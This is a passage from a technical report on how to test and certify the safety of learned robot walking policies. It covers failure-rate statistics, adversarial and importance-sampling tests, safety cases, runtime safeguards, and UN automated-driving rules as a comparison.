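The first rule passes a fifth of the robots that succeed only 80% of the time. The second protects the buyer but rejects a robot that succeeds 95% of the time in about three tests out of four. Longer tests that allow some failures pass more of these good robots. At most one failure in 46 runs, or two in 61, also shows a success rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, and a robot that succeeds 95% of the time would pass these tests 32% and 41% of the time. The tester has to choose the number of runs and the failures allowed before seeing any results.

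Robot researchers often run fewer trials than any of these plans requires. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), for example, uses ten trials per method and task, and gives an approximate 95% interval for every possible score. For nine successes in ten, the interval is 60% to 98%. For ten in ten, its lower end is still only 72%, so a ten-run test cannot show that a robot meets the 90% grasping threshold.

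### Rare failures

For falls, the certifier wants an upper bound on a small probability. If p now stands for the probability of a fall and the robot survives all n runs, the bound follows from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The second step works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. After 1,000 runs without a fall, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the robot falls in at most about 0.3% of runs.

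This bound applies only to the distribution of conditions that the testers used. The simple controller that Shi and colleagues tested could survive 1,000 routine trials and still fall under every learned attack, because the adversary's pushes came from a different distribution. More routine trials would have lowered the 0.3% bound without making the learned attack less effective.

The rule also applies to hours of operation. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), so a test without failures has to last about 3/λ hours. PL d allows a safety function at most one dangerous failure per million hours, so showing by testing alone that it meets PL d takes about three million hours without a failure. That is 342 years of continuous operation for one robot, or almost three and a half years for 100 robots. A single failure raises the requirement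 to about 4.7 million hours.

Strictly speaking, the count of test hours starts again with each new version of the policy. A maker who can retrain a walking policy in twenty minutes will never collect three million hours on one version before release. In simulation, 4,000 copies running at normal speed could collect them in about a month, but the result would be the policy's failure rate in the simulator, under whatever mix of conditions its engineers assumed.

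All these figures assume independent runs, but robot tests often break that assumption. In the benchmark *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated industrial robot does one job after another without a reset, so each job depends on the state that earlier jobs left behind. The benchmark therefore treats the whole run as the statistical unit, unless the analysis accounts for the dependence. Suppose the inspection robot's 1,000 pushes came from ten walks of 100 pushes, each on a different floor. If the floor determines whether the robot falls, the tester has ten trials rather than 1,000, and ten walks without a fall show only that at most 26% of such walks would include one.

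### From a search back to a rate

Falls found by adversarial search can't be used to estimate how often a robot falls, because the search selects for harmful sequences, however rare they are. Even if all 100 attacks succeed, the robot might fall once an hour or once a century in ordinary use, depending on how often similar conditions arise.

*Importance sampling* can recover a rate if testers know how much more often they created each condition than it occurs in use. They draw conditions x from a deliberately dangerous distribution Q instead of the real distribution P, then weight each failure:

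$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\, c_i, \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Here c is 1 if the run ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. A condition that is 500 times as common in the test as in real use gets a weight of 1/500.

Suppose one shove in 1,000 hits the robot as it turns on a wet ramp, and the robot falls in 20% of those cases and never otherwise. Its true rate is one fall in 5,000 shoves, so testers who apply 1,000 randomly chosen shoves would see no fall about four times in five. If they instead apply half of the 1,000 shoves as the robot turns on the wet ramp and see 100 falls, the raw rate is 10%. To correct for the extra ramp shoves, they weight each one by its normal frequency divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is then 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, the true rate.

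The estimate measures a known danger much better than it rules out unknown ones. The other 500 shoves produced no falls, but by the rule of three the robot could still fall in up to 0.6% of ordinary shoves, which is 30 times the estimated total. If one ordinary shove had caused a fall, its weight of almost 2 would have raised the estimate elevenfold.

The method also requires Q to give some probability to every condition that can cause a failure. An adversary that always responds to the same situation with the same push does not do this, so weighting the failures it causes cannot give the robot's failure rate. As in adaptive stress testing, testers also need P, the real frequency of each condition.

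### Two demonstrations

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, applied importance sampling to two policies trained by reinforcement learning at DeepMind. One drove a simulated racing car, and the other kept a simulated humanoid standing after it started in a random posture. The team trained a separate network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The finished policies failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the team used failures recorded earlier in training, when the policies were weaker.

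To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions and tested the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, they sampled conditions in proportion to their natural probability times the square root of the predicted risk. This gives the estimate with the lowest variance if the predictions are right.

| Task | Episodes needed with random testing | Episodes needed with the predictor |
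|---|---|---|
| Find one crash, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one fall, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the crash rate to within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the fall rate to within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five policies, and those for estimating a failure rate are at 95% confidence. For the humanoid, estimating the rate took about 450 times as many episodes as finding one fall. A search can stop at the first failure it finds, whereas a rate estimate has to cover every kind of failure. A standard that provides only enough episodes to find a failure therefore doesn't provide enough to estimate the failure rate.

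Training the humanoid took about 300,000 episodes. Random testing for the same number of episodes would still have had about a 6% chance of finding no falls. Random testing also found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid policy, so it could not rank those 36.

The main weakness is that the predictor relies on earlier versions of the policy. If the finished policy fails in a new way, the predictor may assign a low risk to the conditions that cause the failure, and testers will probably underestimate the failure rate. The humanoid also only had to stay standing in simulation, and it did not face a sequence of pushes. Extending the method to a sequence is hard because the weight becomes a product with one factor per time step. If testers double the probability of the chosen push at each of 100 steps, the weight of that sequence is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 1/10³⁰.

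Researchers at the University of Michigan found a way to avoid this problem for cars. In a first study, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues let the surrounding traffic behave naturally almost all the time and made only sparse adversarial changes, so most factors in the weight are exactly 1. That version relied on hand-made rules to choose when to make the changes.

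Two years later, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a network to choose them (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*). Crashes are so rare that ordinary training got stuck, so the team removed the more than 99% of time steps that had no bearing on safety and trained on the rest.

In simulation on a two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of the adversarial tests. After weighting, this rate agreed with the rate in natural traffic, about 1.6 crashes per ten million tests of 400 metres each. The team wanted to know the rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. In natural traffic, that takes about 30 crashes, or 190 million tests. In adversarial traffic, it took about 91,000 tests on average.

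The team also drove a real car on two test tracks among simulated vehicles. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one, whereas natural traffic would have required about 25 million and 21 million. These reductions are large, but they apply to crashes caused by other vehicles on roads of different shapes. The team did not vary the weather, for instance, so the tests cannot measure the danger it adds.

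Later work on cars also depends on records of ordinary driving. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects test cases from a very large study of natural driving so that they represent real traffic and also cover high-risk situations. A maker of walking robots would first have to collect similar records of shoves, slips and sensor errors.

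### How researchers now test robot policies

Much recent work on evaluating robots concerns arms that handle objects. Researchers measure the arms' average success on real hardware, where every trial takes a person's time. The best of these studies are good examples of careful average-case testing.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, is the largest careful evaluation here, with 1,800 real trials. The team ran 50 real trials for each combination of task, policy and test condition, and usually 200 in simulation. They controlled the starting positions and randomised the order of the policies. They also kept the operator from knowing which policy was running, because an operator who knows may place an object slightly more helpfully or give up on a slow attempt sooner.

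*The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) uses the same precautions. For each starting position, the operator runs every policy in random order before moving to the next, so changes in lighting and wear affect all policies about equally.

Other studies are less strict. *FineART* (2026) fixed 25 starting positions per task in advance and reports 3,400 runs across 23 trained models. Fixed positions make comparisons fair, but they are not a random sample of the positions the robot will face in use. Even if they were, 25 successes in 25 runs would only show a success rate of at least 88.7%. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) has 2,518 runs, about 30 per task and policy. Succeeding in all 30 would be just enough to show a success rate above 90%, but the benchmark draws starting positions separately for each policy and lets the operator decide when a run ends.

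An evaluation with many runs in total may still have few runs per policy or task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that RoboArena, a project in which seven institutions compare policies blind over thousands of runs, reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) measured how sample size affects scores on a benchmark with 54 task variants. With six runs per variant, 324 in all, the overall score fell between 30.7 and 38.5 in 95% of random subsamples, although the model and set-up were the same.

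*Sequential tests* save runs by letting testers stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Conventional tests don't allow this. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, warn that adding trials to an inconclusive test and reanalysing the results invalidates its error guarantee. A maker who repeats a whole test until the robot passes also invalidates the guarantee. A robot with a true success rate just under 90% passes the 29-run test about 5% of the time, but has a more than 60% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

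Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, compare two policies by keeping a running score X. It starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\,\big(1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big),$$

where each r is a result between 0 and 1, and ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how boldly the score reacts. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check X after every trial and declare the new policy better once X reaches 20.

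The same calculation can test a robot against a fixed threshold. For a 90% threshold, 0.9 replaces the old policy's result and ξ is set to 1, so each success multiplies X by 1.1 and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. The robot passes after 32 straight successes, or after 57 runs if it fails once. The fixed plans above needed 29 and 46 runs, so being able to stop or continue at any point requires 3 more runs with no failures and 11 more with one.

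On hardware data from the Toyota study, a plan with a fixed number of trials required 500 for five comparisons. The 2025 method, which counts only success or failure, needed 376. The 2026 method needed 286 because it gave partial credit for completed steps. Partial credit is better suited to testing capability than safety. A robot that carries a bottle of solvent nine tenths of the way and then drops it would earn a high score, so a safety test would have to grade something closer to the hazard, such as how near the robot came to falling. The 2026 method also requires independent trials, as the simple bounds do.

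### Many simulated runs and a few real ones

Testers can also use a small number of real runs to correct a large number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run n trials both on the robot and in a matching simulation, then N more in simulation alone. In its simplest form, their estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_i),$$

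where y is a real result and f a simulated one. If a robot succeeds in 85% of the additional simulated runs, but in the paired runs it scores 80% in reality and 88% in simulation, the estimate is 85 − 8 = 77%.

The team tested two policies for picking up and placing objects, with 60 paired trials and several hundred to about 2,100 additional simulations. The method saved 20% to 25% of the real trials that an equally precise hardware test would have needed. In these cases, the correlation between simulated and real results was about 0.6 to 0.7. In another set-up, the correlation was close to zero and the simulations did not help. This dependence on the correlation is a useful safeguard, because a poor simulator widens the interval instead of distorting the result unnoticed.

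The savings are modest, and the method does not solve the problem of rare failures. If simulation and reality agree in all 60 paired runs, they could still disagree in up to about 5% of all runs, by the rule of three. A million more simulations would not reduce that figure, so the method cannot support a claim of one fall in 100,000 unless the maker has other evidence that the simulator is accurate.

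### What a standard can claim

These limits suggest different wording for each kind of evidence. The numbers in the first row come from the 1,000-run example.

| Evidence | Claim a standard can attach | What the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case test | Under the stated mix of conditions, this version falls in at most 0.3% of runs, with 95% confidence | Independent runs and a stopping rule chosen in advance |
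| Rate estimate | In the stated operating domain, this version falls about so many times per hour, within a stated interval | Measured frequencies of the conditions, some testing of every condition that could cause a fall, and real runs to check the simulator |
| Search that finds a failure | These disturbances, within the stated limits, make this version fall | A repeat of the failure, preferably on the real robot |
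| Search that finds no failure | This search, with this test budget, found no failure within the stated limits | A full description of the search |

The last claim is the easiest to overstate. Testers can strengthen it by training several adversaries from different random starting points. If they train 20 and all fail, they can use the exact bound to conclude with 95% confidence that the next adversary trained in the same way has at most a 14% chance of succeeding. This result applies only to this way of searching, and the 14% is not the probability that the robot will fall in a corridor.

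## Should a standard require tests, a safety case or a runtime safeguard?

A standards committee has to decide what a maker must do to get a robot approved. It could set fixed tests with pass marks. It could ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use. Or it could leave the policy unverified and require a *runtime safeguard*, a separate and simpler mechanism that overrides the policy when the robot nears a limit. Regulators of cars and aircraft have experience with all three, but none is easy to apply to a robot that has to balance.

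### Fixed tests

Car crash tests show fixed tests at their best. In the main frontal test of FMVSS 208, the US standard for protecting people inside a car, a car with belted dummies hits a rigid barrier at up to 56 km/h. For the dummy that represents an average man, the chest may compress by at most 63 mm and each thigh may bear at most 10 kilonewtons. The limit for the head is a score called the head injury criterion:

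$$\text{HIC} = \max_{t_1,\,t_2}\ (t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5} \le 700$$

Here a is the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity, and t₁ and t₂ are the start and end, in seconds, of the worst interval of up to 15 milliseconds. A steady acceleration of 70 g for 15 milliseconds scores about 615 and passes, while 80 g scores about 860 and fails.

A test with a numeric limit leaves little room for dispute. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, US law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and manufacturers certify their own cars against them. Self-certification is tolerable here because the regulator, NHTSA, can buy a car from a dealer, crash it and compare the results with the limits.

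A robotics committee could use this method to assess the harm a falling robot does, regardless of how the robot learned to walk. Testers would topple a 66 kg humanoid onto an instrumented dummy and record the forces on the dummy's head and chest.

The main objection to crash tests is that they cover only a tiny sample of the crashes that happen on roads, and makers design for the ones they expect to be tested on. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced a test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Makers strengthened their cars and the ratings improved. In 2016, the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with top ratings for the driver's side, and only one would have earned a top rating there too.

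Defenders of fixed tests can reply that the gap closed when the institute began rating the passenger side too. They can also say that one crash helps predict similar ones, because steel that holds at 56 km/h will normally hold at 50. The second reply fails for a learned policy's balance, because the simple walking controller withstood the strongest routine pushes and was still vulnerable to learned pushes.

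Fixed tests therefore suit properties that follow from simple physics, such as braking distance, contact force and the impact of a fall. For balance, a committee could fix the disturbance limits and the test budget and let an adversary choose the pushes. Results would lose some of the comparability that makes crash tests useful, because adversaries may differ in skill.

### A safety case

No committee can write a test for every combination of robot, floor and task. A safety case instead requires the maker, who knows the machine best, to explain what could go wrong with a particular robot in a particular place and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

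A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. *Evidence* is a result or a record, and the *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the four-legged inspection robot, the main claim might be that it falls within reach of a person less than once in 10,000 hours of patrol. An invented fragment of the case could divide this into three smaller claims:

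| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot hardly ever falls while pushes, floor grip and sensor errors stay within stated limits | No falls in 30,000 simulated hours of patrol; 20 newly trained adversaries failed to topple it; repeat walks on the real robot | A kind of disturbance that nobody simulated or searched for |
| Conditions in the corridors stay within those limits | Grip measured at 40 points; 200 hours of recorded bumps and tilt errors | A change in the building or its use |
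| The delivered robot runs the tested policy | A digital fingerprint of the software, checked at each start | An update without a new test |

The argument is that the robot will hardly ever fall on patrol if it hardly ever falls when conditions are within the limits, patrols only where conditions stay within them, and runs the tested policy. By the rule of three, 30,000 simulated hours without a fall support a rate of at most one fall in 10,000 hours, provided that the simulated mix of conditions matches the mix in the corridors. A full safety case would also need a claim about the simulator's accuracy.

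UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, applies this approach to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the maker to produce a safety case but does not prescribe a design or a pass mark. The maker must also work through long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and either address each item or explain why it does not apply. An assessor independent of the developers then checks the case.

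UL 4600 also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements taken in service that show whether a claim still holds. Slips per kilometre would be a good indicator for the inspection robot. If the number rose, the operator would know that the second claim was failing, possibly before anybody got hurt.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives more help with the learned component itself. The method, from the University of York, is guidance only and combines reusable patterns of argument with a process for generating the evidence. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. If a requirement is not met, the developers return to an earlier stage.

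*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* presents AMLAS-RL, a version of AMLAS for reinforcement learning that replaces the datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers until the policy is finished, so they cannot train for it. Any robot standard could copy this precaution with little effort.

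The worked example shows why the second team is useful. A simulated delivery vehicle must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones. The developers tested it from random starting positions. The verifiers did the same, then added trials in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

| | Required | Developers, 1,000 random trials | Verifiers, 500 random trials | Verifiers, 250 trials near the obstacle |
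|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met every requirement on average but missed two of them near the obstacle, so the researchers recommend revising the training and test plans. To find these misses, the verifiers needed only to guess where the vehicle might struggle. They did not train an adversary, and a search might well have found worse starting positions.

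### Can a wrong argument persuade an assessor?

An assessor may accept a safety case that is well written and thoroughly documented but wrong. Suppose the inspection robot's safety case relies on floor grip measured at 40 points during the day, and cleaners wash the corridor every night. The claim about corridor conditions is then false, even though all the evidence in the file is genuine.

In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case, finished the year before, should have identified the danger of a fuel leak near a hot pipe. The public inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found the case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for decades. The people who wrote the case had expected it to confirm that assumption.

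The AMLAS-RL example itself has weaknesses of this kind, although it is short and its vehicle is simple. The safety requirement limits the time in unsafe zones to 20 steps, but the tests report an average over all missions. If half the missions spent no time in the zones and the other half spent 32 steps, the average would be 16, which is within the limit even though half the missions exceeded it. The 60.2% success rate, measured over 1,000 trials, has a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound of about 58%, so it does not establish the required 60% at that confidence level. The formulas for a mathematical check of the policy also swap the symbols for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. This is probably a misprint, since the reported results make sense, but an assessor would have to find such errors in a file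 of several hundred pages.

Supporters of safety cases reply that the remedy is a better assessor. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that it supports safety cases for automated cars, but warned that without independent evaluation they could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the maker alone deciding whether its product is safe enough. It asks for independent verification, and for safety standards that makers must still meet after submitting a safety case.

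Independent assessment helps only if the assessor can do more than read the safety case. An assessor who can train a new adversary against the delivered policy and visit the corridor at three in the morning has a real chance of proving the maker wrong. A committee that chooses safety cases should therefore give the assessor access to the policy and a test budget. Without them, a fixed test with a mediocre pass mark might protect people better, because its results can at least show that the maker is wrong.

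### A runtime safeguard

A runtime safeguard is meant to make most of this argument about the policy unnecessary. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, describes the usual arrangement. A complex function, which could be a learned policy, flies the aircraft while a *monitor* compares the aircraft's state with a boundary. A switch passes on the complex function's commands until the aircraft nears the boundary, then hands control to a *recovery function* that is simple enough to verify by conventional means. The designer has to set the boundary so that the recovery function can succeed from any state in which the switch may act.

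The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a runtime safeguard that predicts the flight path and, if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It needs no information about why the pilot got into that position.

A runtime safeguard that assumes nothing about the policy is also valuable for learned controllers, because makers can retrain them quickly. The safeguard's approval remains valid for the next version, so the maker can improve the policy as often as it likes.

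Robotics researchers have developed gentler versions. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, describe *shielding*, which automatically constructs a safety controller that overrides a learned policy's unsafe actions. They call *control barrier functions* a leading formal approach to keeping a robot within a safe set of states. A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. A filter changes the policy's command as little as possible while making sure that

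$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, h.$$

The closer the robot gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses. For a wheeled delivery robot that must stay at least 0.5 m from a person standing still, h is d − 0.5, where d is the distance in metres. Since d shrinks at the robot's speed v, the rule becomes

$$v \le \alpha\,(d - 0.5).$$

With α at 1 per second, the robot may travel at up to 1.5 m/s when it is 2 m away and up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away. The policy can behave in any way, however erratic, within those speed limits.

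But the robot must be able to slow down as fast as the rule requires. Following this curve takes a deceleration of αv, which is 1.5 m/s² at the start, exactly what the delivery robot in the braking example managed on dry concrete. On a wet floor with half the grip, it cannot follow the curve, and the guarantee no longer holds. The maker could set α to 0.5, which the wet floor allows, but the robot would then begin to slow 3.5 m from the person instead of 2 m. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in physical AI, notes that formal guarantees hold only under their stated assumptions. For the delivery robot, those assumptions are about grip and sensing, which are much easier to check than a neural network.

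### A safeguard for a robot that balances

A runtime safeguard needs a safe state to switch the robot into, and a balancing robot may have none within reach. The recovery function would have to restore the robot's balance, which takes time.

The capture point, the spot where a robot must place its foot to come to rest, makes it possible to estimate how much time there is. In the same single-mass model, its distance from the supporting foot grows on its own:

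$$D(t) = D_0\, e^{\,t\sqrt{g/z}}$$

D₀ is the distance at the moment the monitor reacts, g the acceleration due to gravity and z the height of the mass. For a humanoid with its mass at 0.9 m, the distance grows by a factor of about 2.7 in 0.3 seconds. If the recovery function can step up to 60 cm and needs 0.3 seconds to put the foot down, the monitor has to react before the capture point is more than 22 cm away.

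In a humanoid walking at 1 m/s, however, the capture point is already 30 cm ahead of the supporting foot when the body passes over that foot. A monitor with this boundary would interrupt every ordinary stride. To avoid false alarms, it would have to account for the foot already in the air and allow for several recovery steps. The recovery function would then have to plan steps, find clear floor for them and time them correctly. The simple safeguard would then be a second walking controller, and learned attacks have also defeated conventional walking controllers.

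The safeguard may also fail together with the policy. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that redundant components can share software, calibration or power. If the monitor uses the same tilt estimate as the policy, an error in that estimate affects both. An error of 3°, the kind that toppled the controller from the DARPA challenge, misplaces a mass at a height of 0.9 m by almost 5 cm. That uses about a fifth of the 22 cm margin when the policy is also most likely to go wrong. Giving the monitor its own tilt sensor would help.

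Even if the recovery function cannot prevent every fall, a defender of safeguards could argue that it might still reduce injuries by turning the robot away from a person and bending its knees to soften the landing. A maker could verify this with fixed tests on dummies, and the benefit would not depend on what the policy did. The tests would not show that the robot stays upright, so the certifier of a humanoid that walks among people would still need evidence about the policy.

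### The United Nations rules on automated driving

Governments have combined these approaches for self-driving cars. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations established a global technical regulation on automated driving systems. *ADS* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, lists China, the EU, Japan and the United States among the parties in favour, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia as abstaining.

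The global regulation does not bind car makers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country that signed the underlying agreement is expected to start incorporating the regulation into national law, or give written notice that it cannot. A parallel text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Under the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, Regulation No. 185 counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. It would then take effect at once, so the earliest realistic date is late January 2027.

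The rules draw on several kinds of evidence, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) and Sidley's briefing on the draft describe. A walking robot could have an equivalent for most of them:

| Part of the rules | What the car maker must do | Possible equivalent for a walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Run a safety management system, with internal and external audits, from development to use on the road | Audit of training, version control and accident investigation |
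| Simulation | Test virtually and show that the simulation tools are credible | Adversarial search, with paired runs on the real robot |
| Track tests | Demonstrate behaviour under controlled conditions | Push, slope and fall tests in a laboratory |
| Road tests | Demonstrate behaviour in real traffic | Supervised trials at the customer's site |
| Safety case | Argue from this evidence that no unreasonable risk remains | The same, for a stated operating domain |
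| In-service monitoring | Record safety data, investigate and report incidents, and act on the lessons | Reports of falls and near-falls, with hours of use |

The combination makes sense because each part can expose errors in another. Road tests may contradict the simulator, and incident reports may contradict the safety case. Consumer Reports adds that incident reports should include the distance driven, because it is hard to judge risk from a crash count alone. For a robot, the equivalent would be hours of walking near people.

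The rules contain little resembling a crash test. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. For example, the draft that Sidley reviewed requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but sets no numerical performance requirements. The general standard is a competent and careful human driver, and Consumer Reports reasonably asks how anyone would measure that.

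After the vote, experts were still trying to make the requirements and the assessment match. In a paper dated 30 September, Britain identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that had no assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that had no corresponding requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Neither is a complete evaluation requirement. Another British paper lists open questions about the fallback state that a car enters when it cannot continue.

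In some driving systems, one AI model does the whole task, from perception to decision. Japan proposed in October that the UN group consider whether these systems need their own requirements, because their decisions are hard to interpret, hard to reproduce and hard to trace after an accident. Learned walking policies present the same difficulties. The group has extended its mandate by three years to continue this work.

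### How far the comparison with cars goes

A car has one task, so its maker can describe where it drives by road type, speed limit, weather and lighting, and the draft regulation could list typical behaviour of pedestrians, cyclists and animals in an annex. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* treats driving as a useful but incomplete reference for robots, because general-purpose robots take open-ended instructions, handle unfamiliar objects and keep changing what they touch. A factory humanoid might push a trolley in the morning and climb a stepladder in the afternoon. Its maker could write a credible safety case for either task, but could hardly write one for every task a customer might request.

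The standard of the competent human driver does not transfer well either. Licence tests, traffic law and long accident records help define a competent driver, but nothing comparable defines competence and care for a 66 kg machine in a corridor. A human worker would be an odd comparison, because people seldom injure bystanders by falling over.

Carmakers and regulators also have far more data. The European Commission tested warning signs of crashes on records of ordinary driving that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, according to the October papers on GlobalAutoRegs. A walking robot's equivalent might be the distance between its capture point and the nearest reachable foothold, but nobody can say how well that predicts falls in use until operators collect and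 share records.

Finally, cars and robots differ in who checks them. Where an authority must approve a car before sale, it can demand more tests or refuse approval. In the EU, the maker of a robot outside the Machinery Regulation's special categories checks its own product. A safety case could then easily go unread until after an accident, unless a buyer or insurer insists on seeing it.

These differences favour a stricter mixture for walking robots than the UN chose for cars. A committee could require a safety case for a narrow list of tasks and places. It could also require fixed tests with pass marks for braking, contact force and the impact of a fall, and an adversarial search, run by someone other than the maker, for conditions that make the robot lose its balance. The maker could not substitute argument for the tests or the search. If the robot can stop safely, a verified runtime safeguard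 could replace most of the evidence about the policy. If it can't, the safeguard would count as a way to reduce injuries, and the certifier would still have to see how the policy performs under deliberate attempts to make the robot fall.

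## What should an evaluation requirement contain?

A requirement for walking needs the same six elements as the braking requirement for the delivery robot: property, conditions, procedure, measure, threshold and evidence. They are harder to specify for walking because no formula predicts whether a push will make the robot fall. Somebody has to decide what counts as a failure, how large the disturbances may be, how long an adversary may search for failures, and which robot the result applies to. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed answers to most of these questions, but each proposal usually covers only one or two.

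### Where the robot works and what counts as a failure

The requirement should begin with the operating domain, because a result from one place may not hold in another. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore recommend limiting a certificate to a particular setting, such as a hospital ward or an outdoor loading dock. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that even "indoor operation" is too broad, and calls for specifying details such as payloads, tools, workspace, closeness to people and communication conditions.

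Small details of a site can change how hard a test is. In simulation, Shi and colleagues found that an adversary with access to the shape of the ground turned the robot towards the edge of a staircase before toppling it, while on flat ground the adversary attacked directly. A corridor with an open stairwell is therefore a harder test than the same corridor without one, even for a robot that never climbs stairs. A narrow domain costs the maker sales, because the maker needs more evidence before a robot certified for one warehouse can work in another.

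Failure should mean harm or the danger of it, because a high reward or a completed task can hide both. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes a measure that counts a success only if it was safe:

$$\text{safe-success rate} = \frac{\text{trials completed without an unacceptable violation}}{\text{all trials}}$$

This is better than a plain success rate, but it can still rank robots in the wrong order for safety, as an invented comparison shows:

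| Outcome of 100 patrols | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 84 | 80 |
| Completed, but struck a test dummy hard | 6 | 0 |
| Not completed, stopped safely | 8 | 20 |
| Not completed, fell | 2 | 0 |

Robot A has the higher safe-success rate, 84% against 80%, but eight of its patrols were dangerous and none of Robot B's were. The survey recommends reading the rate together with the four outcomes. A safety requirement should also limit the dangerous outcomes directly. It needs a separate minimum for completed patrols too, because otherwise a robot could pass by refusing to walk. Qin and colleagues likewise hold that EmbodiedGovBench, their proposed benchmark for keeping robots under control, should not reward a system for refusing everything.

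Defining failure by harm makes testing more expensive. Testers can identify a fall by eye, but they need motion tracking to establish that a robot lurched 40 cm towards a person and recovered.

### How large the disturbances should be

Disturbance limits should come from measurements in the operating domain, because a test with limits that are too small misses real dangers, and limits that are too large make the maker spend months on conditions that never occur. Measurements also show which parts to disturb. Shi and colleagues disturbed the orientation estimate because its errors are significant, but not the joint sensors, since modern ones have negligible errors. They support the 3° limit with a recording, but for the limits on commands and foot forces they cite only practical experience with robots in the field.

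Setting a limit requires many recordings. If a maker records n walks under similar conditions, the chance that the next walk has a larger error than any of them is 1/(n + 1). After one walk that chance is 50%, and after 99 it is 1%. To be 95% confident that at most 1% of walks exceed the recorded peak, the maker needs 299 walks. Each one requires an accurate outside measurement of the robot's orientation, so this may well be the most expensive part of the requirement.

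Measured limits also reward better engineering. A maker that improves its estimator until the error never exceeds 1.5° can justify a 1.5° limit, which makes the test easier for its policy to pass. The maker cannot reduce the limits on floor grip or shoves in the same way, because those depend on the site.

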